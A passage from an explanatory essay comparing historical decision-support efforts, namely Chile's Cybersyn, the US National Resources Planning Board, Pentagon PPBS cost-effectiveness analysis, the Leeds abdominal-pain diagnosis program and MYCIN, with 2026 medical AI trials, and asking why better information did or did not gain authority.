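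The software, called Cyberstride, would look for unusual changes in those figures. It used Bayesian forecasting, which starts with a probability for each possible explanation and revises it as new data comes in. In an invented example, a mill that normally makes 100 rolls of cloth a day reports only 80. This could be one bad day or the start of a lasting drop, and past experience suggests that 80% of such dips last only a day. The next day the mill reports 80 again. If a second low figure has a 90% chance of appearing after a lasting drop but only a 5% chance after a single bad day, the probability of a lasting drop rises from 20% to (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05), or about 82%, so the mill now deserves attention. Cyberstride also had to recognize gradual and accelerating trends.

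Beer hoped that the government could then give up its long printed reports, which relied on monthly or yearly data, and concentrate on the firms that most needed help. The design also included a simulator, which would let officials try out economic policies before adopting them, and an operations room, which would bring all the information together for decision-makers. Beer wanted factory workers to use the room too, so he helped design controls that didn't require typing.

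### How much of Cybersyn worked

Medina (2011), in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*, writes that Cybersyn was "never completely implemented". Its four parts got very different distances:

| Part | Purpose | How far it got |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Telex network | To carry production figures and messages | Worked across the country in October 1972 |
| Cyberstride | To detect unusual changes in production | A temporary version gave results in a trial in March 1972, but the permanent one first required a study of every nationalized firm |
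| Economic simulator | To test policies in advance | In its early stages in March 1972 |
| Operations room | To display information for joint decisions | The team built a prototype, which Allende visited in late 1972 |

The telex network faced its biggest test in October 1972, when thousands of truck owners went on strike to halt the economy and prepare the way for a coup. The government extended the network beyond industry and used it to find out which roads were open, track its own trucks and send fuel and raw materials where they were most needed. Beer estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day. Americas Quarterly reports that 50,000 trucks blockaded the streets of Santiago, while the government guided 200 into the city on roads that were still open.

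Medina credits the network with helping the government survive the strike. It gave officials an information advantage, because they could learn about a blocked road and respond faster than before. Nobody can say whether the government would have fallen without it, and the 200 trucks also needed drivers willing to defy the strike. The useful part of the network was a set of old telex machines that let people tell one another what was happening, not Beer's forecasting methods.

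Jacobin's *The Misadventures of Cybersyn* (2024) is harsher, calling the project "a masterful branding effort". Some evidence supports this. Beer urged the government to feature Cybersyn in its propaganda, and the futuristic operations room, the project's best-known image, never moved from its prototype site to the presidential palace. But the network's use during the strike is hard to dismiss as branding.

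Beer and Flores drew different lessons from the strike. Beer wanted to extend cybernetics from production to distribution and consumption. Flores still found Cybersyn useful, but he came to think that even a finished system couldn't deal with runaway inflation, falling copper prices, hoarding or the lack of foreign credit. The United States had helped cause the credit shortage by cutting aid and discouraging banks from lending to Chile. With better factory data, the government would have known more about the resulting shortages, but it would still have lacked the money.

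On September 11, 1973, air force jets fired rockets at the presidential palace. Allende died that day, and Cybersyn ended with his government.

### What separated the two projects

Chile got a working network within a year of Beer's arrival, while the Soviet Union spent more than a decade on commissions. The most obvious difference is that Cybersyn had the support of the people it depended on. Allende approved it, and Flores held the post most directly connected with running the nationalized factories. Glushkov had support from Kosygin for a time, but the statistical agency, the finance ministry and the industrial ministries could all obstruct him.

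However, Cybersyn also required far less. Beer needed some idle telex machines and time on one computer, whereas Glushkov wanted to build thousands of sites at a cost of 20 billion rubles. A small Soviet network might have met less resistance, and Allende's coalition partners might have fought over a project as large as OGAS. The comparison therefore suggests that political support matters, but we can't tell from it how much.

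Cybersyn doesn't fit neatly into the four outcomes. The government was absorbing it into its own administration until the coup, and the generals did not overthrow Allende because of it. Its end is therefore weak evidence that institutions resist better information. Cybersyn more clearly shows the gap between capability and power, since its telex network helped the government move supplies during a strike but was no help when the air force turned against the government.

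## Planners and systems analysts in the US government

American planners and analysts made two serious attempts to improve how their government set priorities. The National Resources Planning Board advised President Franklin Roosevelt until Congress abolished it in 1943. In the 1960s, economists at the Pentagon introduced a new way to compare weapons and draw up the defense budget. The secretary of defense had hired them and often took their advice, an advantage Kantorovich lacked in Moscow.

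### The National Resources Planning Board

The National Resources Planning Board began in 1933 as an office to plan public works during the Depression. The Social Security Administration's *Report of the National Resources Planning Board* describes a small group under the president's uncle, Frederic Delano, which moved into the Executive Office of the President in 1939. The board mostly did research. In 1938 its predecessor, the National Resources Committee, published an estimate of income distribution that put the poorest third of families and single people below $780 a year. According to the encyclopedia entry *National Resources Planning Board (NRPB)*, the board also studied where to locate industry in wartime and planned for the postwar period.

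In March 1943 Roosevelt sent Congress two reports from the National Resources Planning Board and asked Congress to give both full consideration that session. The *National Resources Development Report for 1943* (1943) included a program for the postwar economy. The other report, which took three years to prepare, reviewed a decade of relief policy and proposed that the government provide work for people who couldn't find it and expand social insurance.

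Congress instead passed a law in June 1943 that closed the board and prohibited any other agency from taking over its functions. Conservatives had gained seats in the 1942 elections, and many of them saw the board as a way to extend the New Deal into peacetime. The board had also wanted to review river and harbor projects, which the Army Corps of Engineers built and members of Congress liked to win for their districts. Roosevelt's 1939 *Transmittal to Congress of the Progress Report of the National Resources Committee* had defended the board's work as "democratic planning" because elected representatives would make the decisions.

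The board was *blocked*, although some of its work survived. For example, a conference it organized on returning soldiers helped prepare the GI Bill of 1944, which paid for veterans' education. The board knew more about American incomes and resources than most members of Congress did, but the argument in 1943 was largely about how much the government should do for the unemployed, which better statistics couldn't settle. The case is therefore good evidence that advisers without decision rights are easy to remove, but weaker evidence that Congress rejected a better answer to a question it wanted answered.

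### Program budgets and cost-effectiveness

After the Second World War, the US Air Force set up RAND, a research organization whose economists studied which bombers, bases and missiles gave the most defense for the money. Two of them, Charles Hitch and Roland McKean, explained their approach in *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age* (1960). In 1961 Robert McNamara, a former president of Ford, became secretary of defense and put Hitch in charge of the Pentagon's budget. Alain Enthoven, another RAND economist, led the department's systems analysts.

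Until then, the Army, Navy and Air Force had largely drawn up their own budgets. *Performance Budgeting*, a 1997 review by Congress's auditors at GAO, describes the old process as duplicative, inequitable and limited to one year at a time.

A *program budget* groups spending by purpose, whereas an ordinary budget lists expenses such as pay, fuel and buildings. The Air Force's Minuteman missiles and the Navy's Polaris submarines both existed to deter a nuclear attack, but the Navy paid for Polaris out of the same budget as its other ships. Hitch put Minuteman and Polaris in one program so that McNamara could compare them directly. He also projected costs several years ahead, because a weapon that costs little in its first year may cost far more later.

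The procedure became known as the Planning-Programming-Budgeting System, or PPBS. In the planning stage, officials chose objectives. In programming, they chose forces to meet those objectives and estimated their costs over several years. In budgeting, they turned the first year of that program into a request to Congress.

To choose between forces, the analysts used *cost-effectiveness comparisons*, which ask how much of a stated result each option gives for the same money. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the Pentagon has $7.2 billion to spend on missiles that could strike back after a surprise attack:

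| | Missiles in silos | Missiles on submarines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of each missile over ten years | $10 million | $16 million |
| Missiles that $7.2 billion buys | 720 | 450 |
| Share that survives the attack | 50% | 90% |
| Share of survivors that work | 80% | 80% |
| Missiles that can strike back | 288 | 324 |

Each missile able to strike back costs about $22 million if it is based on a submarine and $25 million if it is based in a silo, even though the silo missile has the lower purchase price, at $10 million.

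The answer depends on the survival rates. If 60% of the silo missiles survived, 346 could strike back and silos would be the better choice. The two options are equal when about 56% of the silo missiles survive. No missile force had been through a nuclear attack, so analysts had to estimate the rates from weapons tests and assumptions about Soviet accuracy. A careful analyst would therefore report the 56% break-even rate as well as the recommendation.

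### The Minuteman force and the TFX

The analysts had some success in limiting the number of missiles. McNamara stopped at 1,000 Minutemen, though Air Force leaders wanted many more and General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, talked of 10,000.

Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, a colleague at the Pentagon, set out the reasoning in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). They estimated that 400 one-megaton warheads, if they reached their targets, would kill 30% of the Soviet population and destroy 76% of Soviet industry. With 800 warheads, the figures would be 39% and 77%. The second 400 would destroy little more industry, and the first 400 were enough to deter any government that could be deterred.

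The analysts' calculation gave McNamara a strong argument for limiting the number of missiles, but it did not produce the figure of 1,000. Desmond Ball's history *Politics and Force Levels* (1980) traces that figure mostly to bargaining among McNamara, the White House, the Air Force and Congress. Some of President Kennedy's advisers thought that several hundred missiles would be enough.

The TFX, a fighter-bomber later named the F-111, went much worse. The Air Force wanted an aircraft that could fly long distances and attack at low altitude, while the Navy wanted one that could patrol above its ships for hours and land on a carrier. McNamara decided in 1961 that one design should serve both, which he expected to save about $1 billion. Military evaluators preferred Boeing's proposal, but in 1962 McNamara chose General Dynamics's, partly because its two versions would share more parts. Senate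 investigators later learned that no written cost study supported his judgment.

The Navy's version was too heavy for carriers, and its program ended in 1968. The Air Force flew its own versions into the 1990s, so the aircraft was still useful, but without a Navy version the main reason for a shared design was gone.

McNamara and the civilian heads of the Air Force and Navy chose the contractor without going through Enthoven's office, so the TFX reflects worse on McNamara's judgment than on cost-effectiveness analysis. He had the authority to overrule the military, but in this case he would have done better to listen to it.

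### Johnson extends the system to civilian agencies

The Pentagon's system impressed President Lyndon Johnson, who announced on August 25, 1965, that the rest of the government would adopt it. GAO quotes him as hoping it would help find better and cheaper ways to do jobs, improve judgment through more accurate information and make decision-making as modern as the space program. In October the Bureau of the Budget sent instructions to 22 agencies and encouraged 17 others to take part. The agencies had to define their programs by purpose, justify their choices in memoranda and estimate costs over several years.

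Radin's *The Evolution of the Policy Analysis Field* explains that the early analysis units were meant to sit at the top of an organization and serve its senior executives. This worked only if the executives wanted analysis. *Program Analysis Revisited*, a RAND overview (Novick, 1971), found that managers rarely asked for studies except in a crisis. It also called recruiting and training analysts the largest single problem in applying the method.

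Civilian programs were also often harder to measure. A missile can have a fairly clear purpose, but a school program might be meant to raise test scores, keep teenagers out of trouble and reduce segregation. As with the Depression jobs agency, analysts couldn't calculate how much each aim should count.

Congress continued to vote money under its existing accounts, so agencies had to translate their programs back into the old categories. Congress had already seen a similar reform after a commission under former president Herbert Hoover recommended organizing budgets by activity and accomplishment in 1949. GAO reports that agencies complained the new requirements came on top of the old ones. It also reports that the economist Arthur Smithies found members of Congress dissatisfied in 1954, feeling that they had lost something and gained little.

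In June 1971 President Nixon's budget office told agencies that they no longer had to submit the program memoranda and multi-year plans. The political scientist Allen Schick concluded in *A Death in the Bureaucracy* (1973) that the system had never become part of the routines agencies used to prepare their budgets.

Analysts stayed in government after the paperwork ended. Banfield's *Policy Science as Metaphysical Madness* describes how they spread through the executive branch and then into Congress, which set up the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 and the Congressional Budget Office in 1974. Congress had adopted the analysts' methods and could now answer the president's experts with its own.

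Presidents also tried other governmentwide systems, including Nixon's Management by Objectives and Carter's Zero-Base Budgeting, which required agencies to justify existing spending as well as increases. In 1993 Congress passed a law requiring agencies to set goals and report their performance. GAO advised against expecting even that law to remove political conflict from the budget.

### Wildavsky's critique and the defenders' reply

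Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, gave the best-known critique in his 1969 article *Rescuing Policy Analysis from PPBS*. As the title suggests, he supported analysis, but he objected that PPBS made agencies produce huge amounts of data and paperwork every year, whether or not anyone had a question the data could answer.

He also argued that nobody knew how to do program budgeting. Most government activities have several purposes, so any way of grouping them will hide some of the choices. A veterans' hospital, for instance, could belong under health, veterans' benefits or the training of doctors. Officials who put it under health can easily compare it with other hospitals but not with veterans' pensions.

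Wildavsky thought the Pentagon was a misleading model for the rest of the government. RAND had studied defense for years before McNamara arrived, so he could hire experienced people with theories, methods and a common vocabulary. The civilian agencies got the forms without that preparation. Wildavsky wanted them to separate analysis from the annual budget and do a few studies on questions their leaders cared about.

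Harlow largely agreed in *On the Decline and Possible Fall of PPBS* (1973). He argued that the system's supporters had a naive idea of politics and that the system had failed for exactly the reasons early critics had given. He added that its productive parts could work without the overall framework.

Enthoven and Smith replied from experience that the system had improved defense choices. Before 1961, they pointed out, the Army had planned for a long war and the Air Force for a short one. Their best example is a recount of the Soviet army. Western planners had counted 175 Soviet divisions and concluded that NATO could not hold Europe without nuclear weapons. The analysts asked how the Soviets could fill 175 divisions with about 2 million soldiers when the US Army needed almost a million for 16. They found that many Soviet divisions were under strength and that even the full ones were much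 smaller than American divisions. By their figures, NATO's ground forces roughly matched the Warsaw Pact's.

This was an information advantage on an important question, and it came from arithmetic the services could have done themselves. But it was a success for analysis, which Wildavsky supported, and it didn't require a program budget. The argument for the whole system has to be that people take analysis more seriously when money depends on it. That is plausible for the Pentagon under McNamara, but it was less true of civilian agencies, where Congress often ignored the new categories.

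### The Pentagon keeps the system

McNamara left office in 1968. Melvin Laird, the second secretary after him, kept PPBS but gave the services the lead. They proposed their own forces within spending limits, and the analysts reviewed the proposals. By then the military had learned to do cost-effectiveness studies, and each service could produce one that favored the weapon it wanted. In the early 1960s civilian analysts had come close to displacing the service chiefs in some decisions, but that depended on having a secretary who wanted them to.

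The system is still in use. In 2003 the Pentagon added "execution" to the name, which made it PPBE, and the Department of Defense's *PPBE Reform* page says it has been a cornerstone of the department's decisions for over 60 years. Large organizations also keep procedures because they are hard to replace, so the system's long life doesn't prove that it works well.

Congress had enough doubts to set up the Commission on PPBE Reform, whose *Final Report* (2024) recommended significant reform after two years of work. The commission's *Final Report Fact Sheet* lists 28 recommendations based on more than 400 interviews, and calls for a new process in which strategy would determine spending more rigorously. Hitch had the same aim in 1961. Robert Hale, a co-chair of the commission and former Pentagon comptroller, told reporters that the changes could take up to five years, according to Air & Space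 Forces Magazine.

So far the Pentagon has modified PPBE rather than replaced it. In its *DoD PPBE Reform Implementation Plan* (January 2025), the Department of Defense emphasized better data analysis and acknowledged that it can't reform the process without Congress and the White House budget office. Later that year it sent Congress a list of modest requests in its *FY 2026 President's Budget Activities and Proposals* (2025). It asked for two years instead of one to spend 5% of its operating funds, because offices rush to spend money before it expires at the end of the year. It also asked to move up to $40 million between procurement items without prior approval, instead of $15 million.

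Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has promised much bigger changes to how the military buys weapons. In a speech that used the word "speed" more than 25 times, he rejected "incremental improvements," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth*. But the money still comes from Congress, and War on the Rocks (2025) published a warning that the whole transformation could fail if the members who control spending don't support it. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Durable Defense* (2026), the results are also unlikely to last without structural change. In 2026 the *Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE) Reform* page of the Department of War, the administration's new name for the Defense Department, still refers to "modernizing" the process.

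The department also has trouble with its own figures. In November 2026 it failed its ninth annual audit in a row, although most of its units passed for the first time, according to an official cited in *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organizing finances* (Stone, 2026). Some of its cost estimates may still be right, but after 60 years of program budgeting, the Pentagon can't fully account for its money.

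### Too little authority or poor information

The analysts may have failed to gain lasting power because they lacked the authority to make decisions, or because their information was worse than they believed. If they failed for lack of authority, they should have done well whenever a powerful official backed them. More authority would sometimes have made things worse if the problem was their information.

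A dispute over missile defense supports the first explanation. McNamara argued that the Soviet Union could defeat an American missile shield by adding warheads, which would cost less than the shield. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and many members of Congress wanted one anyway. McNamara and his analysts could overrule a general, but they could not overrule President Johnson, who faced an election in 1968. In a speech in September 1967, McNamara explained why a large shield against the Soviet Union would be futile and announced a smaller one against China.

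In Vietnam, the information itself was bad. The war had no front line to show who was winning, so American commanders counted enemy dead. They hoped to kill enemy soldiers faster than North Vietnam and the Viet Cong could replace them. Officers knew that high counts helped their careers, and soldiers often couldn't or didn't want to tell dead guerrillas from dead civilians. For *The War Managers* (1977), Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed Army generals who had served in Vietnam. Of those who answered, 61% said that units often inflated the body count, and only 2% considered the ratio of enemy to American deaths a valid measure of progress.

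The other half of the calculation, enemy strength, was no more reliable. In 1967 the military command estimated it at just under 300,000, while Samuel Adams, an analyst at the CIA, argued that it could be as high as 600,000. Without knowing enemy strength to within a factor of two, no one could tell when enemy losses would exceed replacements.

Even an accurate body count would have been a poor guide to progress. Enthoven's analysts studied reports of small battles and found that the enemy started most of them. They reasoned that an army that chooses when to fight can also limit its losses, so extra American troops would not necessarily wear it down. Enthoven made this argument to McNamara in the spring of 1967, when General William Westmoreland wanted some 200,000 more soldiers. Johnson approved roughly a quarter of that number, but the strategy remained the same.

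Enthoven and Smith later wrote that the war had suffered from too little systematic analysis, not too much. They had reputations to protect, but the 1967 memoranda support their claim. The commanders had the decision rights but relied on a bad measure, while the analysts who recognized the problem had no authority over strategy. Vietnam is therefore evidence for both explanations. Some of the best criticism of the numbers came from the systems analysts, which complicates the common view of the war as a defeat for systems analysis.

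## Computer diagnosis in hospitals: the Leeds program and MYCIN

An information advantage is easier to test in medicine than in defense planning. McNamara's analysts could not check how many missiles would survive a Soviet attack, but a surgeon who operates on a patient with abdominal pain usually learns within hours whether the diagnosis was right. In trials in the 1970s, two computer programs performed at least as well as senior doctors on difficult medical tasks. A program from the University of Leeds in England diagnosed sudden abdominal pain, and Stanford University's MYCIN chose drugs for severe infections. Doctors continued to make the decisions, and neither program came into general use.

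### How the Leeds program made a diagnosis

The surgeon F. T. de Dombal and his colleagues at Leeds chose abdominal pain partly because a short list of diseases accounts for nearly all cases. In their first trial, seven diagnoses covered 97% of patients. About half the patients had "non-specific abdominal pain", a label for pain with no apparent cause, and 28% had appendicitis. Surgeons need to tell these two apart because an inflamed appendix can burst if they wait too long, but operating too readily puts some patients through unnecessary surgery.

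The program relied on Bayes' theorem, which Cybersyn's software also used to tell one bad day at a factory from a lasting drop. It needed to know how common each disease was among past patients, and how often people with each disease had each symptom or sign. The numbers in this example are illustrative, and there are only two diseases:

| | Appendicitis | Non-specific pain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all patients | 40% | 60% |
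| Pain has moved to the lower right | 50% | 10% |
| Pain gets worse when the doctor presses and lets go | 70% | 20% |
| Appetite is normal | 20% | 50% |

Suppose a patient has all three findings. Multiplying down the columns gives 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.028 for appendicitis and 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.006 for non-specific pain. The probability of appendicitis is 0.028 / (0.028 + 0.006), or about 82%. Without the appetite finding it would be 92%, so the normal appetite counts against appendicitis but doesn't outweigh the other two findings.

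This multiplication is correct only if the findings are independent among patients with the same disease. Suppose the doctor also notices tense abdominal muscles, which have the same 70% and 20% frequencies but always occur together with the pain on letting go. The calculated probability would rise to 94%, even though the doctor has learned nothing new. The method also can't identify a disease that isn't on its list.

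### The first trial at Leeds

The Leeds team ran its first trial from January to December 1971 and published the results in 1972. For each of 304 emergency patients, the researchers entered into the program what a registrar, a mid-ranking hospital doctor, had found at the first examination. They did not show the program's answer to the surgical team, and later compared it with the final diagnosis, which usually came from an operation.

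The program diagnosed 91.8% of patients correctly, compared with 79.6% for the most senior clinician to see each patient and 77% for the registrars, who had collected the program's data. If anything, the comparison favored the doctors. Senior clinicians often saw patients hours later, when the signs had become clearer. The program's errors also included ten cases it could not have diagnosed. Eight of these patients had conditions outside its list, and for the other two the doctors couldn't agree on what they had found.

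The program also made fewer of both mistakes that surgeons worry about. It recognized 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis, while the senior clinicians recognized 75. It mistook non-specific pain for appendicitis six times, compared with 27 times for the clinicians. A surgeon could have reduced one kind of error by being more cautious or more aggressive, but only by making more errors of the other kind.

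De Dombal's team did not want the Leeds program to replace anyone. They compared it to a stethoscope, which a doctor can disregard if the sounds don't fit the rest of the case. They left treatment entirely to the clinician.

The trial continued into 1972 and reached 552 patients, and the program's accuracy stayed similar. Surprisingly, the doctors improved too. The share of appendixes that burst before surgery fell from 36% to 4%, according to de Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks, and unnecessary operations also dropped sharply. After the trial closed in August 1972, both figures rose back toward their old levels.

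That relapse is good evidence that something about the trial had helped, though not necessarily the program's advice, since the surgical team had worked without it for the comparison in 1971. De Dombal and colleagues suggested that doctors might also benefit from constant feedback and from the discipline of collecting data in a form a computer could use.

### The eight-center study

A much larger study followed in the 1980s. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reported on eight centers, more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. The doctors were more junior than those in the first trial. They filled in a standard form, and a desktop computer compared each patient with 6,000 earlier ones from 13 countries.

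| | Before the system | With the system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First doctor's diagnosis correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Surgical team's diagnosis correct after tests | 57.9% | 74.2% |
| Appendixes already burst at operation | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Unnecessary operations per year | 313 | 174 |
| Patients put at risk by a serious management error | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Patients who died | 1.20% | 0.92% |

The fall in deaths was not statistically significant (p = 0.34). If the system had made no difference to mortality, chance would have produced a gap at least that large about a third of the time. But the falls in burst appendixes and unnecessary operations were far too large to explain by chance.

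However, this was a before-and-after study. Most of the hospitals collected data for about a year, installed the system and then collected data for two more years. Other changes during that time could have contributed to the results, and people often work more carefully when they know they are being studied. Adams and colleagues checked that the mix of patients had stayed similar, and half the centers introduced the system in stages to allow for the effect of being watched. These precautions make the results more believable, but a randomized trial would have given stronger evidence.

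The computer did much worse than it had at Leeds. Where doctors used it and the final diagnosis was known, its first choice was right 68.2% of the time, or just over 70% after adding the cases that doctors had thought too obvious to enter. Both figures were only a little better than the first doctors' own 65.3%, and below the surgical teams' 74.2%. Adams and colleagues point to the juniors' inexperience as the difference from the original trial. The program's accuracy depends on the examination that supplies its data, so part of its advantage in 1971 may have come from the skill of the Leeds registrars.

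### Forms, feedback or the computer

The improvement in patient care may have had little to do with the computer. Doctors had to record the same symptoms and signs on a form every time, and some received regular reports on how often they had been right. In *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, a review for the British Journal of Surgery, Sutton (1989) attributed much of the benefit to the structured forms and some to the feedback. He criticized the earlier studies for poor design, bias and selective reporting, and wrote that the program lacked "common sense" and was less accurate than clinicians.

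Sutton supported the last point with a test at three Scottish hospitals, reported in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (1989). In 6,962 cases, a program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain was right 48% to 59% of the time, and an amended version was right 56% to 62% of the time. The clinicians were right 65% of the time. Sutton concluded that programs based on Bayes' theorem had no useful role in diagnosing this kind of pain.

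Researchers in the eight-center study had already compared some of these aids by dividing 112 doctors at half the centers into groups with different kinds of help. Initial accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.7% with forms alone, and to 64.8% with forms and computers. The forms therefore account for 11 of the 19 percentage points gained. In a small comparison published in 1987, junior doctors' accuracy also rose, from 51% to 69%, when they used structured history sheets.

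In 1991 the program's supporters published a more direct comparison, with 12,506 patients at Whipps Cross Hospital in London and Airedale General Hospital in West Yorkshire. De Dombal, Dallos and McAdam (1991), in *Can computer aided teaching packages improve clinical care*, found that forms with live computer advice worked better than forms alone, but that forms with a computer teaching package worked at least as well as forms with live advice. Junior doctors could apparently learn much of what the program offered and then manage without it at the bedside.

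Sutton was therefore right that the forms accounted for much of the improvement, but he went too far in dismissing the computer. It added some benefit in both comparisons, even if its main contribution was to train inexperienced doctors. The evidence that the computer diagnosed better than senior surgeons is much weaker, because it comes from one hospital in the early 1970s and later results elsewhere contradicted it.

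### Why few hospitals kept the program

In 1987, seven health districts in England's North Western Region began a trial of the system. Only two were still using it routinely after 12 months. For *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* (1993), Clyma and Lancaster interviewed chief executives, consultants (the most senior hospital doctors) and clerical staff to find out why. They identified a lack of support from consultants, negative attitudes among junior doctors and too little clerical help.

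Cost does not seem to have been the obstacle. Adams and colleagues put the hardware at £2,500, plus £500 a year for maintenance, and estimated that national use would save about £5 million a year in direct costs. Only four of the 76 users who answered a survey after the eight-center study disapproved of the system on principle, but about 30% complained that it took too much time when they were busy. Several centers had found it valuable to have a part-time assistant who could enter data and follow up cases, which fits the North Western districts' trouble with clerical support.

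Airedale kept the program far longer. In 1990, W. A. McAdam, a surgeon there, and his colleagues described twelve years of experience with it. McAdam also helped run the studies, so the hospital had the kind of senior support that the North Western Region lacked.

The Leeds program was *contained* in a few hospitals by the early 1990s. Consultants could effectively end its use by ignoring it, and they had little need to oppose it because it had no authority. The case is fairly good evidence that a useful tool can disappear when nobody in charge makes time for it. It is weaker evidence on whether doctors would resist a machine with a large and reliable lead over them, because the evidence for such a lead had become doubtful by the time hospitals were deciding whether to use the program.

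### MYCIN and the idea of an expert system

MYCIN's designers at Stanford built an *expert system*, a program that applies rules drawn from human specialists, whereas the Leeds program calculated from the records of past patients. MYCIN had about 450 rules and about 1,000 facts in tables, and it could consider 120 organisms as the cause of an infection.

*Details of the Consultation System* includes a rule for bacteria whose identity is uncertain. If they are rod-shaped, grow in oxygen and are negative in a standard staining test, there is strong evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that they belong to the family Enterobacteriaceae. Another rule excludes five antibiotics, with a weight of 1, if the patient has meningitis, an infection around the brain and spinal cord.

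Specialists set these weights by judgment rather than from measured frequencies. When two rules supported the same conclusion, MYCIN multiplied the second weight by the gap between the first weight and 1, then added the result to the first weight. For example, if a rule with a weight of 0.5 also pointed to Enterobacteriaceae, the combined weight would be 0.8 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.9.

MYCIN worked backward from a possible conclusion, looking for rules that could establish it and checking whether their conditions held. It prompted the doctor for any missing facts. The doctor could ask why a fact was needed, and the program would display the rule it was checking.

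The designers kept the rules separate from the code that applied them, so they could change a rule without rewriting the program. They also removed the medical rules to make an empty version, EMYCIN, to which they added rules for subjects as different as electronics and tax advice. The technique of writing down specialists' rules also spread to industry, most famously with XCON at Digital Equipment Corporation.

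Expert systems worked best on narrow problems that a fixed vocabulary could describe. Outside those limits they could fail in ways that no doctor would. As a trick, the computer scientist John McCarthy once entered a male patient with a sample of amniotic fluid, and MYCIN accepted the entry. Rules also went out of date. Active work on MYCIN ended in 1978, and within five years a new generation of antibiotics had changed the treatment of many common infections. Someone would have had to revise the rules by hand.

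### The blinded evaluation of 1979

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reports a test of MYCIN on ten difficult cases of meningitis. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists and three less senior people each recommended treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight experts from other institutions then rated all the treatments without knowing who had chosen them, or that a computer had chosen some of them.

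| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable infection, out of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 1 |
| Treatment the patients received | 46 (57.5%) | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 1 |
| Lowest-rated Stanford specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but it beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80. With only ten cases, it is safer to conclude that it matched the Stanford specialists than that it surpassed them. Matching them was still impressive, since three of the five would have qualified as national experts by the standard used to choose the evaluators. MYCIN also recommended drugs sparingly. The physicians who had treated the patients gave two or three drugs in eight of the cases, although one or none would have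 been enough in six of those.

The test had a narrower purpose than the Leeds studies. It measured whether experts approved of the prescriptions on paper, and the experts often disagreed with one another. Nobody found out whether patients would do better if their doctors consulted MYCIN.

### Why MYCIN never reached the wards

MYCIN's builders planned to test it on hospital wards but never did. They explain in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* that they knew doctors would probably find it unacceptable for "mundane reasons" unrelated to the quality of its advice.

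A doctor who wanted that advice would have had to find a terminal, log on and type answers to 50 or 60 questions. Many of the answers were laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers, but the team lacked the resources to connect the machines. MYCIN also shared a research computer with other projects, and a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour when that computer was busy. Doctors could phone a specialist in much less time, and most were satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics.

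The project was also running out of people and money. Two of its infectious disease experts were leaving Stanford. Medical funding agencies wanted a finished product, while the agencies that continued to pay were interested in AI research. The builders preferred to work on new programs that would fix MYCIN's technical shortcomings.

*Major Lessons from This Work* admits that MYCIN's developers had believed in the "better mousetrap" theory, in which a program that solves an important problem well will spread by itself. It also mentions legal liability and professional pride as reasons to expect resistance. A physician who follows a recommendation without understanding the alternatives may be negligent, and professionals tend to think they are right until someone gives them a reason to doubt it. But MYCIN never got far enough to meet any such resistance.

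MYCIN's builders withdrew before hospitals had to choose whether to use it, so it is misleading to say that doctors blocked it, and none of the four outcomes fits it well. The case is good evidence that matching experts in a test isn't enough to get a system used, but we can't infer much from it about how doctors would have responded to a convenient version.

The team's next system, ONCOCIN, helped doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic follow complicated chemotherapy plans and went into limited use in May 1981. It took five to seven minutes to use and replaced a paper form that doctors would have filled in anyway. Doctors could overrule its recommendations, and the builders stressed in training that the physician made the final decision. The system became much more popular when the team added a printer that produced notes on each visit, which saved doctors from dictating them. These doctors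 were willing to use an expert system if it saved them work and left the decisions to them.

### Medical AI in 2026

AI systems now have a larger measured lead over doctors in diagnosis than the Leeds program had. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) presented results for MAI-DxO, which simulates a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, debate them and choose the next question or test. It correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Park (2026) reported in the Korean article *의사보다 낫네* that generalist physicians scored 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On cases from American emergency departments, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%.

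TechCrunch pointed out that specialists or teams would handle the hardest of these cases in a real hospital, so the study did not compare the system with the strongest physicians available. The Leeds researchers had compared their program with the most senior clinician on the case. Still, most patients see a generalist before a specialist, and the results on emergency cases suggest that the system would often help at that stage.

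The cases were simulations, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that they did not show what would happen to patients. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. MAI-DxO has no authority over treatment, and Microsoft presents it as a tool to help physicians diagnose.

AI-supported breast cancer screening in Sweden already has the kind of evidence that the Leeds program lacked. Gommers and colleagues reported in The Lancet in January 2026 on a randomized trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI support caught 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it. False alarms did not increase. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference was not statistically significant. Earlier results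 from the trial showed that AI reduced the number of readings radiologists had to do by 44%.

The AI in the Swedish trial sorted the images by risk, so that one radiologist could read most of them and two could read the riskiest. Radiologists still decided which women to call back for further tests. If screening programs adopt this arrangement widely, the profession will have *absorbed* the method. It will keep the right to make these decisions but may need fewer people to make them.

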